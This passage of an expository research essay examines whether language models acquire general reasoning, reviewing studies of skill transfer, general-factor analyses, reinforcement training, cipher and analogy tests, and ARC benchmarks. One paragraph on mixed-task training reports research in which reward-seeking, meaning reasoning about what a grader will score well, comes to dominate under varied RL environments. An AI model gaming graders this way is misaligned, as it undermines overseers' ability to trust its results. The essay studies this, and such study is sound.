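The composite task is hard because even a solution that uses 15 of the 16 correct bits does no better than guessing whether the total is odd or even. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four, and training provides almost no signal about which choices of 16 are close to correct. Once a network has learned the four simple subtasks, it needs to combine only four intermediate answers. Networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task much faster than networks with one,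 which fits this explanation.

Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived, and that many real skills don't need such broad training. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to be trained on a library of books. All of the broad training in this experiment was also on components of the target skill. The experiment shows how practising arithmetic could make algebra learnable, but it gives no reason to expect the same benefit from practising something unrelated, such as writing sonnets.

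Skills that have nothing in common can still become entangled in the same network. In another experiment, each network learned two composite skills that depended on different bits. When the researchers removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one skill recoverable, they could often recover part of the other too. Entanglement varied a lot between networks. These results are another reason not to treat shared neurons as evidence of a shared method.

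### In-context learning from genomes

The networks in the regression experiments trained only on lists of examples and answers, so they practiced learning from examples directly. Language models pick up this ability from ordinary text. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether it can also arise from training on DNA. They used Evo2, a family of models trained mainly to predict the next nucleotide (A, T, C or G) in a DNA sequence.

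The researchers wrote 100 rules for transforming strings of eight bits, such as reversing the string, flipping every bit, or writing all ones if most of the bits are ones. In each trial they replaced 0 and 1 with randomly chosen nucleotides, showed the model up to 128 examples of one rule, and gave it a new string to transform. For comparison, they gave Qwen3, a family of language models, the same tasks with random digits in place of nucleotides.

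Each doubling of the number of examples raised accuracy by about the same amount. With 128 examples, the Evo2 models with 7 and 40 billion weights got slightly over 40% of new strings right, and the Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights got close to 35%. The models did better than a baseline that repeats the most common output in the prompt, and the baseline didn't improve with more examples.

These scores reflect a limited ability to infer rules. Both families were nearly perfect when the output was always the same and did well when it depended on a single bit, but their accuracy was only about 20% when it depended on all eight. The 128 examples also included half of the 256 possible strings, but never the test string. Evo2's lead over Qwen3 may come from the format, since Evo2 was trained only on long strings of a few letters. Breslow and colleagues note that Qwen3 can easily copy a string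 in a more familiar layout, but copied only 12.5% correctly in this one.

Even so, the result is good evidence that in-context learning doesn't require human language or text that contains other people's reasoning. Breslow and colleagues attribute the ability to predicting richly patterned data at large scale. They didn't vary the training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of scale.

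### Mixing different kinds of task

Most of these experiments vary the items, rules or functions within one family of tasks, whereas a language model's training text covers subjects as different as chess and tax law. The argument that training favors a general method applies only if that method takes up less of the model's capacity than all the narrow methods it would replace. One formula can solve 500 regression tasks, but 500 tasks from 500 subjects may have little in common beyond copying, comparing and tracking which items go together. Training on them could produce shared methods for those steps and narrow methods for everything else.

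A few experiments have mixed tasks that differ more. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) trained models to follow rules for replacing one piece of text with another. The rules came from restricted families, which involved only repeated letters, only repeated patterns or only mirrored patterns. Models trained on one family could apply new rules of the same kind but scored 0% on less restricted rules. Models trained on several families together could follow unrestricted rules, an improvement that more rules from a single family did not produce. All the rules still involved replacing text, however. The number of rules also mattered. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) reports accuracy between 71% and 88% after training on 2,000 such rules, and zero with 500 or fewer.

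Results from other mixtures are less encouraging. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained small models on two tasks at once, with tasks such as finding the deepest path in a structure. Each task left out some problem sizes or shapes that the other included, and the researchers hoped the models would carry over what they learned from one task to the other. They found no such transfer. The models also did worse than those trained on one task, though the drop was smaller when they wrote out their reasoning.

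*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) found that probes generally recovered more information from the network's internal activity as the number of training tasks increased. Transfer to a new task was less reliable and depended on which tasks the network had learned together. Adding tasks also changed how much practice each one received, and the researchers controlled for this in only one comparison.

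Reinforcement learning may also favour general strategies because they can earn reward more often. If a model trains in 100 environments, a habit that helps in only one of them earns reward in about 1% of attempts, while a habit that helps everywhere can earn it in all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model in which the general strategy is reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will score well. When the environments are varied enough, this strategy comes to dominate, even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way of measuring which training pressures make such traits more common in real models. Reward-seeking could work across unrelated tasks because all of them have a grader, so a model could learn it without learning any structure that the tasks share.

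## Whether abilities improve together

Varied training can produce a general method in a small network, but nobody can afford to train thousands of large language models from scratch to see whether the same happens in them. Test scores are cheaper evidence. If models rely heavily on one general ability in every subject, those that are good at mathematics should also be good at law and programming, and training that improves a model's mathematics should improve its other abilities too. Models do tend to be strong or weak in most subjects at once, but training improves different subjects much less evenly.

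### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, lies behind them all. The usual way to look for such a quantity starts with a table that has a row for each person (or each language model) and a column for each of $K$ tests. Researchers rescale every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, which turns model $i$'s result on test $j$ into a standard score $z_{ij}$. They then find the weighted sum

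$$G_i = \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j z_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j^2 = 1$$

that varies most from model to model. This sum, the first principal component, is the simplest version of a general factor. Each column contributes a variance of 1, so if $G$ has variance $\lambda_1$, it accounts for $\lambda_1/K$ of the variance in the table. When every pair of tests has the same positive correlation $r$, that share is

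$$\frac{\lambda_1}{K} = r + \frac{1-r}{K}$$

Five tests with correlations of 0.5 therefore give a factor that accounts for 60% of the variance. Five unrelated tests still give 20%, so the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests. Factor analysis, a closely related method, counts only the variance the tests share, and its percentages tend to be somewhat lower. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50%.

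### The factor in language models

The largest of these studies, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), used scores on 12 tests from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. Ilić and Gignac narrowed the sample from 3,862 models to 591, mostly by removing near-copies. All 66 correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

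Some of that strength probably comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and the tests on European and American history correlated at 0.97. Ilić and Gignac had planned to fit four abilities underneath the general one, but that model gave impossible results (negative variances), so the 66% comes from a model they chose after seeing the data. They avoided calling the factor intelligence because it might reflect what the language models had learned more than how well they reason.

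Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, similarly found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). They also gave ten models tests adapted from psychology, including the picture version of RAVEN, the figure puzzles that Gendron and colleagues had turned into text. Scores on this version had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks.

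That would be an important exception, since these puzzles are meant to test abstract reasoning with little help from knowledge. But the correlation of 0.09 comes from ten models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models also did worse on pictures than on text in all three of the study's tests, so poor vision may have hidden any reasoning ability they had.

The number of factors also varies between studies. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an early study of 29 models on 27 tasks, found three factors instead of one.

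### A factor that may have weakened

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines how the general factor changed over time, using published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 of the models had scores on all five main benchmarks, and among those the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

Splitting the models by release date gave a different result. On four benchmarks, the share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the following six months, and 64% after that. Krakauer attributes the rise and fall to how companies built their models. At first they all used the same method, larger networks and more text, so every skill improved together. Later they specialised in different things, such as long written reasoning, code and tool use.

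The explanation is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. The 64% comes from four models, and four unrelated tests taken by four models would typically give a first component of around 60% by chance. The earlier decline comes from groups of eight and seven models. It also coincided with a rise in the average score from 59% to 80% on a five-benchmark version of the comparison. As models approach the top of a test, the differences between them shrink, and correlations can weaken even if the underlying abilities are as connected as before. Krakauer describes the results as provisional because of the small samples.

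After subtracting each model's general score, Krakauer also found that 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, and took this as a sign that gains in one skill come at the expense of another. But the average is not evidence of a trade-off, because the subtraction itself forces most of this result. The benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general score, so a model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and five quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4.

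Competition mathematics remained correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school word problems with short programming tasks (0.53). This suggests that smaller groups of related skills exist alongside the general factor.

### Thomson's thousand skills

Even a strong and stable factor wouldn't prove that a general ability exists. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that positive correlations also appear when tests draw on overlapping sets of small, unrelated skills.

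Suppose there are 1,000 skills, and a model's strength in each one is independent of its strength in every other. Each test draws on a random 500 of them, and a model's score is the sum of its strengths in those 500. Two tests then have about 250 skills in common. If each skill has variance 1, every test score has variance 500, and the covariance of two scores is the number of skills they share. The expected correlation is

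$$r = \frac{250}{\sqrt{500 \times 500}} = 0.5$$

The overlap varies little from pair to pair (standard deviation about 8 skills), so nearly all the correlations lie between 0.47 and 0.53. The first component of twelve such tests would account for 54% of the variance, close to what psychologists find in people. Each test would have to draw on 730 of the 1,000 skills to match the average correlation of 0.73 in language models.

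This example involves no general ability. The factor roughly measures the number and strength of a model's skills. For a language model, the skills that many tests share might include reading the question correctly, telling the answer options apart and giving the answer in the expected form. The quanta that Michaud and colleagues proposed could also be shared skills of this kind.

We can't tell from a large first component whether one ability or many overlapping skills produced a table of scores, because the table looks much the same either way. Thomson's model illustrates this even if it doesn't describe real tests. Those aren't random samples of skills, and it may seem unlikely that a history exam and a set of word problems share 73% of what they require.

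### Bigger models are better at everything

Unlike the skills in Thomson's theory, those of language models are almost certainly not independent. Companies usually train larger networks on more text, and the added size and text improve many skills at once. If two tests each have a correlation of 0.8 with size and have nothing else in common, they will have a correlation of 0.64 with each other. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of weights and its score on the general factor.

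In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to remove the effect of model size from public scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks. Kearns predicted each model's scores from its number of weights, then compared the differences between actual and predicted scores across tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Subtracting the steady improvement over time from Krakauer's data similarly reduces the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%.

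The remainder isn't a measure of general ability. The number of weights is only a rough proxy for what makes a model better, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much they were trained and on what. Adjusting for size may also remove part of the general ability the researchers are looking for, if larger models do better because they have learned more general methods.

Kearns also argues that the general factor in earlier studies was mostly a proxy for model size. In a standard analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor explained 72% of their shared variance. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes model size, three factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But that analysis also put the scores on a logit scale, which stretches differences near the top and bottom, so that moving from 95% to 99% counts for about ten times as much as moving from 50% to 54%. With the logit scale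 but without model size, the factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. So the change of scale seems to have split the general factor, and including size made almost no difference. Since the three factors can be correlated with each other, there could still be a higher-level general factor.

### Text, code and other kinds of data

Training experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can change one thing about a model and see what else changes. But Thomson's objection still partly applies. In the example with 1,000 skills, training that strengthened all 500 skills behind one test by the same amount would also raise the score on a second test, by half as much. Which other tests improve is therefore better evidence of a general ability than whether any do, since a general ability should help even on tests with quite different content.

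*Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) found that transformers trained on text could adapt to very different kinds of data with little further training, which seemed to suggest that they had learned something general. In *Transformer language models are doing something more general*, Numendil (2022) speculated that most of training goes into finding weights that are useful in many domains, and only a little into the task at hand. Later work made the 2021 result less surprising, since even the random transformers that Zhong and Andreas studied can do a good deal once their input and output layers are trained.

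Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tested a narrower idea, that learning to program helps with other tasks. They trained models with 374 million weights on mixtures of English web text and source code, using five different random starts for each mixture. In one version, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less English. In the other, they added code to 132 billion tokens of English and trained comparison models on the same total number of tokens in English alone.

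Training on code helped models translate English sentences into a formal notation. In the simpler of two notations, the trend line for sentences that put familiar phrases in new positions rises by about 15 to 17 percentage points between no code and all code. Practice at closing brackets, which code and the notation both require, probably doesn't explain the gain, because more code mostly didn't make the brackets in the models' answers more reliable. The models seem instead to have got better at working out who did what to whom.

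If the models had learned a general way of recombining familiar parts, it should also have helped them turn active English sentences into passive ones, a task that also tests recombination. Accuracy on that task fell as the share of code in the training data rose. It fell even when the models were trained on just as much English, so a shortage of English can't fully explain the drop.

On a large collection of other tasks, training on code improved arithmetic, especially with longer numbers, but lowered scores on general knowledge, implied meaning and the shared meaning of word parts. With the total amount of text fixed, the average effect on multiple-choice tasks was not significantly different from zero ($p = 0.10$). The effects varied much more from task to task than chance would explain ($p = 0.0002$), so the abilities did not improve together. These models were very small, however, and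 larger ones may benefit more from code.

### Reinforcement training on mathematics

Current models learn much of their reasoning from reinforcement training, the later stage in which a verifier scores their attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models this way on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics. One was Qwen3-14B-Base, which had no training in following instructions, and the other was Gemma-3-12B-IT, which did. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

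| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
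| Use of software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

On 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse. This is some evidence against the idea that practice in mathematics strengthens a single ability underlying all the others. It is an imperfect test, though, because Gemma barely improved at mathematics and so had little to transfer. Qwen, which improved a lot at mathematics, gained on 8 of the 14 benchmarks and lost on 6.

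Qwen's largest gain outside mathematics was 42 points on answering questions about a passage, though it probably learned little about reading. The scoring compares the words of the model's answer with a short reference answer, so extra words lower the score, and a model with no training in conversation tends to keep writing after it has answered. Learning when to stop could account for much of the gain.

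Training by imitation separated the abilities further. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen to copy worked solutions from a larger model, its score on AIME rose to 63.0, nearly twice what reinforcement training achieved. But its score fell from 29.4 to 18.8 on LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, and from 66.2 to 22.0 on following instructions. On one set of science questions its score fell from 42.2 to zero, but on GPQA Diamond, which also tests science, it rose to 56.1, so the model clearly hadn't forgotten its science. Its solutions may have become too long for the first science test, which allowed only 4,096 tokens, or it may have stopped giving answers in the form the grader expected.

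Other studies find that reinforcement training does less damage than imitation, though it may not help much. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that models trained only on mathematics kept a more even set of skills after reinforcement training, but improved little outside mathematics. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), scores on general reasoning and programming stayed level or rose slightly.

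### How training can transfer without teaching anything new

Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixture of gains and losses. In their mathematical model, a network first picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out, and training changes how often it picks each one. If $x$ is a training problem and $x'$ a new one, the probability of strategy $z$ on the new problem becomes

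$$\pi_{\text{after}}(z \mid x') \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(z \mid x') \left[\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(z \mid x)}\right]^{c}$$

where $c$ measures how similarly the network represents the two problems. (With many training problems, there is one such factor for each.)

Suppose a network has two strategies, algebra and trial and error, and uses each half the time on the training problem. Algebra works there, so training raises its share to 90%. On a new problem with $c = 0.5$, the network originally used algebra 30% of the time. Multiplying 0.3 by $\sqrt{1.8}$ and 0.7 by $\sqrt{0.2}$, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives algebra a new share of 56%. If only algebra solves the new problem, the network's success rate rises from 30% to 56%. If only trial and error works, the success rate falls from 70% to 44%. The training has transferred in both cases,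 although the network has learned no new strategy.

One experiment tested whether real models behave this way. Qwen answered each of 240 questions 16 times before its training in mathematics and 16 times after, and another language model grouped the answers by their main idea. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used binary search in 8 answers, compared pairs of items directly in 6, and used a third approach in 2. After training, it used binary search in all 16.

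About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that was absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to tell whether these approaches were new, because an approach that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of 16-answer samples.

Results from repeated attempts are also mixed. Qwen's chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem in one attempt roughly doubled, but the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, a difference of only two problems out of 30. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely managed, the share rose from 34% to 51%. In the mathematical model, changing how often the network uses strategies it already has can produce either result.

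### Puzzles, games and terminals

Several studies train models on something other than mathematics. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) reports an average gain of 8.22% on mathematics after a model trained on a set of logic puzzles. Training on all the puzzles together worked better than training on any one of them. The gains were largest on fairly hard problems and negligible or slightly negative on the easiest and hardest. The paper attributes the gains to skills such as ruling out possibilities and checking that an answer fits every constraint.

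Transfer in the other direction seems weaker. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of the four improved its mathematics, though puzzles helped least. Its logic and puzzle scores barely changed when it was trained on other domains. If training had strengthened a general method of reasoning, logic should have improved at least as much as mathematics.

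*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests a reason for this lopsidedness. Mathematics, science and code are common in the text that models learn from before reinforcement training, so a model may already be capable of far more mathematics than it shows, and almost any practice in careful problem-solving can bring that ability out. Abstract logic puzzles are rarer in that text, so models have less untapped ability to solve them. If this explanation is right, a rise in mathematics scores after puzzle training is rather weak evidence that skills transferred from puzzles to mathematics.

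In *Play to Generalize* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text learned to play Snake and a game about rotating objects. It then did better on picture-based reasoning tests, and training on both games helped more than training on either alone. These games differ more from the tests than puzzles do from mathematics, though the games and the tests both require reading images.

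*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model on a different kind of task, predicting how a computer system will respond to a command. After 100 steps of reinforcement training on text terminals alone, the model's score on terminals rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose on software engineering (52.0 to 63.5), web search (20.2 to 32.0) and calls to outside tools (53.5 to 58.5). The paper attributes these gains to general knowledge of how systems react to actions and how errors spread.

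The gains on the other three domains appeared within the first 10 steps. That is very little time to learn how systems behave, which suggests a simpler explanation. The model had no earlier training in simulating anything, so it may first have learned what the task was, for instance that it should give a terse error message where it would normally offer help. That would improve its score in every domain at once.

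### Better methods or better habits

Training on mathematics can improve a model's planning by teaching it a method that works for both kinds of problem, such as working backwards from the goal, or a habit that helps with almost any long problem, such as checking each step or writing more before it answers. Only the first kind of transfer is evidence that a model applies the same abstract structure to different material.

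A habit such as checking one's work can have large effects. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right 95% of the time, then learns to catch half of its mistakes, raising its accuracy to 97.5% per step. Its success rate rises by only 2.5 percentage points on one-step problems, but from 60% to 78% on 10-step problems and from 0.6% to 8% on 100-step problems. A habit of checking would therefore help most on problems of medium length, in any subject. *LogicPuzzleRL* found its largest gains on problems of intermediate difficulty, which fits a habit of checking about as well as a transferred method of deduction.

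Answer length is just as hard to rule out. Answers in Cheng and colleagues' experiment grew longer as training went on, and their analysis of approaches wouldn't detect a new habit such as checking every step, because it groups solutions only by their main idea. Familiarity with a format can also be mistaken for reasoning, as in Yun and colleagues' experiment, where nearly all the benefit remained when they shuffled the answers.

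One study nearly separates the effect of learning a habit from the effect of practising a subject. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to write mathematical proofs with the help of a textbook. A model that learned to consult the book on its own improved by 1.7 percentage points on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding information, and by 2.3 points on CL-bench, a test of using new material in the prompt. Models that practised proofs with fixed passages from the book scored below the original model on BrowseComp-Plus. Both kinds of training involved mathematical reasoning, so the difference probably came from learning to look things up. The gains are small, and every trained model got worse at carrying out set procedures.

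A habit like this is a general method, because it works in subjects that were absent from the training, but it isn't abstract reasoning in itself. Checking a step takes knowledge of the subject, so a model could carry the habit from mathematical proofs to legal arguments and still rely on separate narrow methods to spot the mistakes in each.

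## How models do on unfamiliar problems

A model with many narrow methods and a model with general ones can get the same scores on problems that resemble their training data. Their scores should differ on problems that need the same reasoning but where memory can't help. Researchers have built many tests on this principle since 2023. The models of that time often did badly on them. The best current models do very well on several, though it is less clear how they do it.

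### Changing what memory could supply

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tests models on altered versions of familiar tasks, which it calls counterfactual, such as addition in base 9. Ordinary text contains many sums in base 10 and very few in base 9, but the method is the same except that a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 15 is 42 in base 10 and 43 in base 9. A model with a general procedure for adding should do about equally well in both, while one whose procedures suit only base 10 should do worse in base 9. GPT-4 and other models of the time did worse on the altered tasks but still beat guessing on most of them, so their methods transferred in part.

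One difficulty is that an altered task may be harder for reasons that have nothing to do with memory. People would also make more mistakes in base 9. It therefore helps to give both versions to people and calculate how much further the model's score falls:

$$D = (M - M') - (H - H')$$

Here $M$ and $H$ are the model's and people's accuracy on the ordinary task, and $M'$ and $H'$ are their accuracy on the altered one. If $D$ is near zero, the change lowered the model's accuracy no more than it lowered people's.

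Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 and people on three-by-three grids of digits that follow a pattern, with one cell left blank. In the original puzzles the blank was always at the bottom right. When they moved it elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%, so $D$ is about 39 points. GPT-4 could say where the blank was, so it had understood the format. Replacing the digits with other symbols barely changed accuracy for GPT-4 or people. GPT-4's method therefore worked with other symbols but depended on the blank coming last, where the next token comes in ordinary text.

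### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW. Ciphers are useful for these tests because the most familiar shift is also the hardest. According to *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a shift of 13 is by far the most common in web text, because forums use it to hide spoilers. But decoding it takes 13 steps per letter in either direction, more than any other shift. A shift of 25 takes only one step per letter, since moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one.

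Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode seven-letter strings. When it answered directly, it got almost none right at most shifts. When it wrote out one letter at a time, its average accuracy was 32%. Suppose that GPT-4 was counting along the alphabet and that each step worked with probability $q$. It would then decode a whole string at shift $n$ with probability

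$$q^{\,7\min(n,\,26-n)}$$

With $q = 0.99$, the predicted accuracy is 93% at a shift of 1, 43% at 12, 40% at 13, and 93% again at 25. GPT-4's accuracy also fell between 1 and 12 and recovered towards 25, which suggests that it was following a procedure with some errors. Many of those errors were ones a person following the procedure might make, such as moving the right number of places in the wrong direction.

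At 13, however, the accuracy jumped instead of reaching its lowest point. It also depended heavily on whether the answer was a real word:

| Answer | Shift of 4 | Shift of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Common words, such as "mariner" | 53% | 70% |
| Nonsense strings, such as "xcbrouw" | 8% | 26% |

A pure counting procedure would do equally well on words and nonsense, and better with a shift of 4 than a shift of 13. A model that only remembered familiar ciphers would not be expected to get steadily worse between 4 and 12. GPT-4 seems to have used both a procedure and its memory of what such answers usually look like. It also did almost perfectly on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic and had trouble mainly with the alphabet.

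Training in reasoning weakened the effect of familiarity without removing it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as reliably as from the first, which earlier models could not do. But on shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote more reasoning for a shift of 12 than for the more common shift of 13. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that prompts spelling out a strategy help most with uncommon shifts, in tests that included GPT-4o and o3-mini. This may be because the prompts explain what to do at the end of the alphabet.

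### The dispute over scrambled alphabets

In a letter-string analogy, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 scored above the average of 57 students on most types of these problems. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

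Critics replied that GPT-3 had seen the alphabet countless times. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, and Lewis and Mitchell therefore wrote problems that used an invented alphabet, which they printed in the prompt. On average across the alphabets Lewis and Mitchell used, people solved 75% of the simplest problems, GPT-3 solved 49% and GPT-4 solved 45%. People did about as well with scrambled letters or unfamiliar symbols as with the normal alphabet, while the models did much worse. The gap between people and GPT-3 was far smaller on problems with an added complication, such as switching from letters to numbers. People solved 36% of these and GPT-3 solved 33%, though GPT-3's figure leaves out the symbol alphabets. The evidence that people reason more robustly than the models therefore comes mainly from the easiest problems.

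Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that GPT-4 had trouble with counting, not with analogy. One of their reordered alphabets contains the runs "k w b f z t" and "q a h v g m". If "q a h v" becomes "q a h m", the last letter has moved two places, so "k w b f" should become "k w b t". Solving this requires knowing how far apart the letters are, and GPT-4 could name the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time. Without code, it solved 21.7% of the analogies. When it could write and run code, which it used to look up the letters' positions, it did about as well as people. The same system solved 22.5% when told not to use code.

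The comparison with and without code is good evidence that finding positions was a large part of the problem. In the 2024 version of the paper by Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 failed nine of ten problems in which it had to extend a sequence by a letter two places on, and on these it hadn't used code to measure the gap. But trouble with counting is a less convincing explanation for failures on problems that only require the next letter. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that models could usually name the next letter in an invented alphabet, and the models still did badly on these problems.

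Code also turns scrambled letters into ordinary numbers, which makes the problem familiar again. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve new problems by converting them into ones they know, and that GPT-4 chose the conversion itself. This is a fair reply, because choosing a suitable conversion is part of reasoning by analogy. But GPT-4 still handled the abstract rule much better in one format than in another, as Llama 2 did in the experiments by Yun and colleagues.

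Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the scrambled-alphabet problems to five newer models:

| Model | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the earlier study got 51.5% right on the problems with letters two places apart. A scrambled alphabet is therefore no longer a general obstacle for language models, though it still is for some. The test is more familiar than it used to be, because the problems have been public for years and all use the same alphabet. But if the models had simply memorized the answers, their scores probably wouldn't differ so much.

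The lowest scores may be partly due to how answers were marked. When the task was to repair a sequence of letters spaced two places apart, with one letter wrong, Qwen got 3% and GLM got 7%. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 with code got all ten problems of this kind wrong, but each answer followed a rule other than the intended one that also fitted the example. Sorting problems are ambiguous in the same way. The invented alphabet begins "x y l k w", so if "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", the rule could be to sort the letters or to swap the second and fourth. A model that swaps them is using the less abstract rule, but it isn't making a mistake.

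### ARC puzzles and games

In Chollet's ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of "before" and "after" coloured grids and has to work out the rule, such as removing the top and bottom objects, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are supposed to require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't help with the next.

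Scores have risen fast. The best entry in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of a hidden set of problems from the original ARC-AGI, and an early version of OpenAI's o3 later scored 88% on another hidden set. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests. Smaller systems have improved too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition, where entries had to be able to run offline, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

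ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that come with no instructions. A player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while the best models scored below 1% in March 2026. As *Schema* (2026) explains, the score depends on how many levels a player completes and on how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. If people need $h$ actions for a level and the model needs a larger number $a$, the level counts for roughly

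$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model would score only 1% if it finished every level but took ten times as many actions as people do. Very low scores can therefore come from slow exploration as well as failure to understand the game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapted one. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the 99.9% score to the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game.

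An earlier experiment suggests that this is only partly right. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that kept GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning available during play and compressed it when it grew long. With this harness, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Keeping a player's own notes reveals nothing about a game's rules, and a person who forgot each move would also play badly, so the gap between the setups mostly reflects memory during play. Even the lower scores are far above the earlier scores of less than 1%.

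Astra's notes also resemble abstract reasoning. For one game, which it had to figure out as it played, Astra recorded the current level, which way a central hub was facing, the length of each mechanism and what each control did. A description like this keeps the same parts while their values change. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, took the notes as support for the view, which Marcus had defended for years, that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. Marcus's main reservation is that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

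### Right answers from unintended rules

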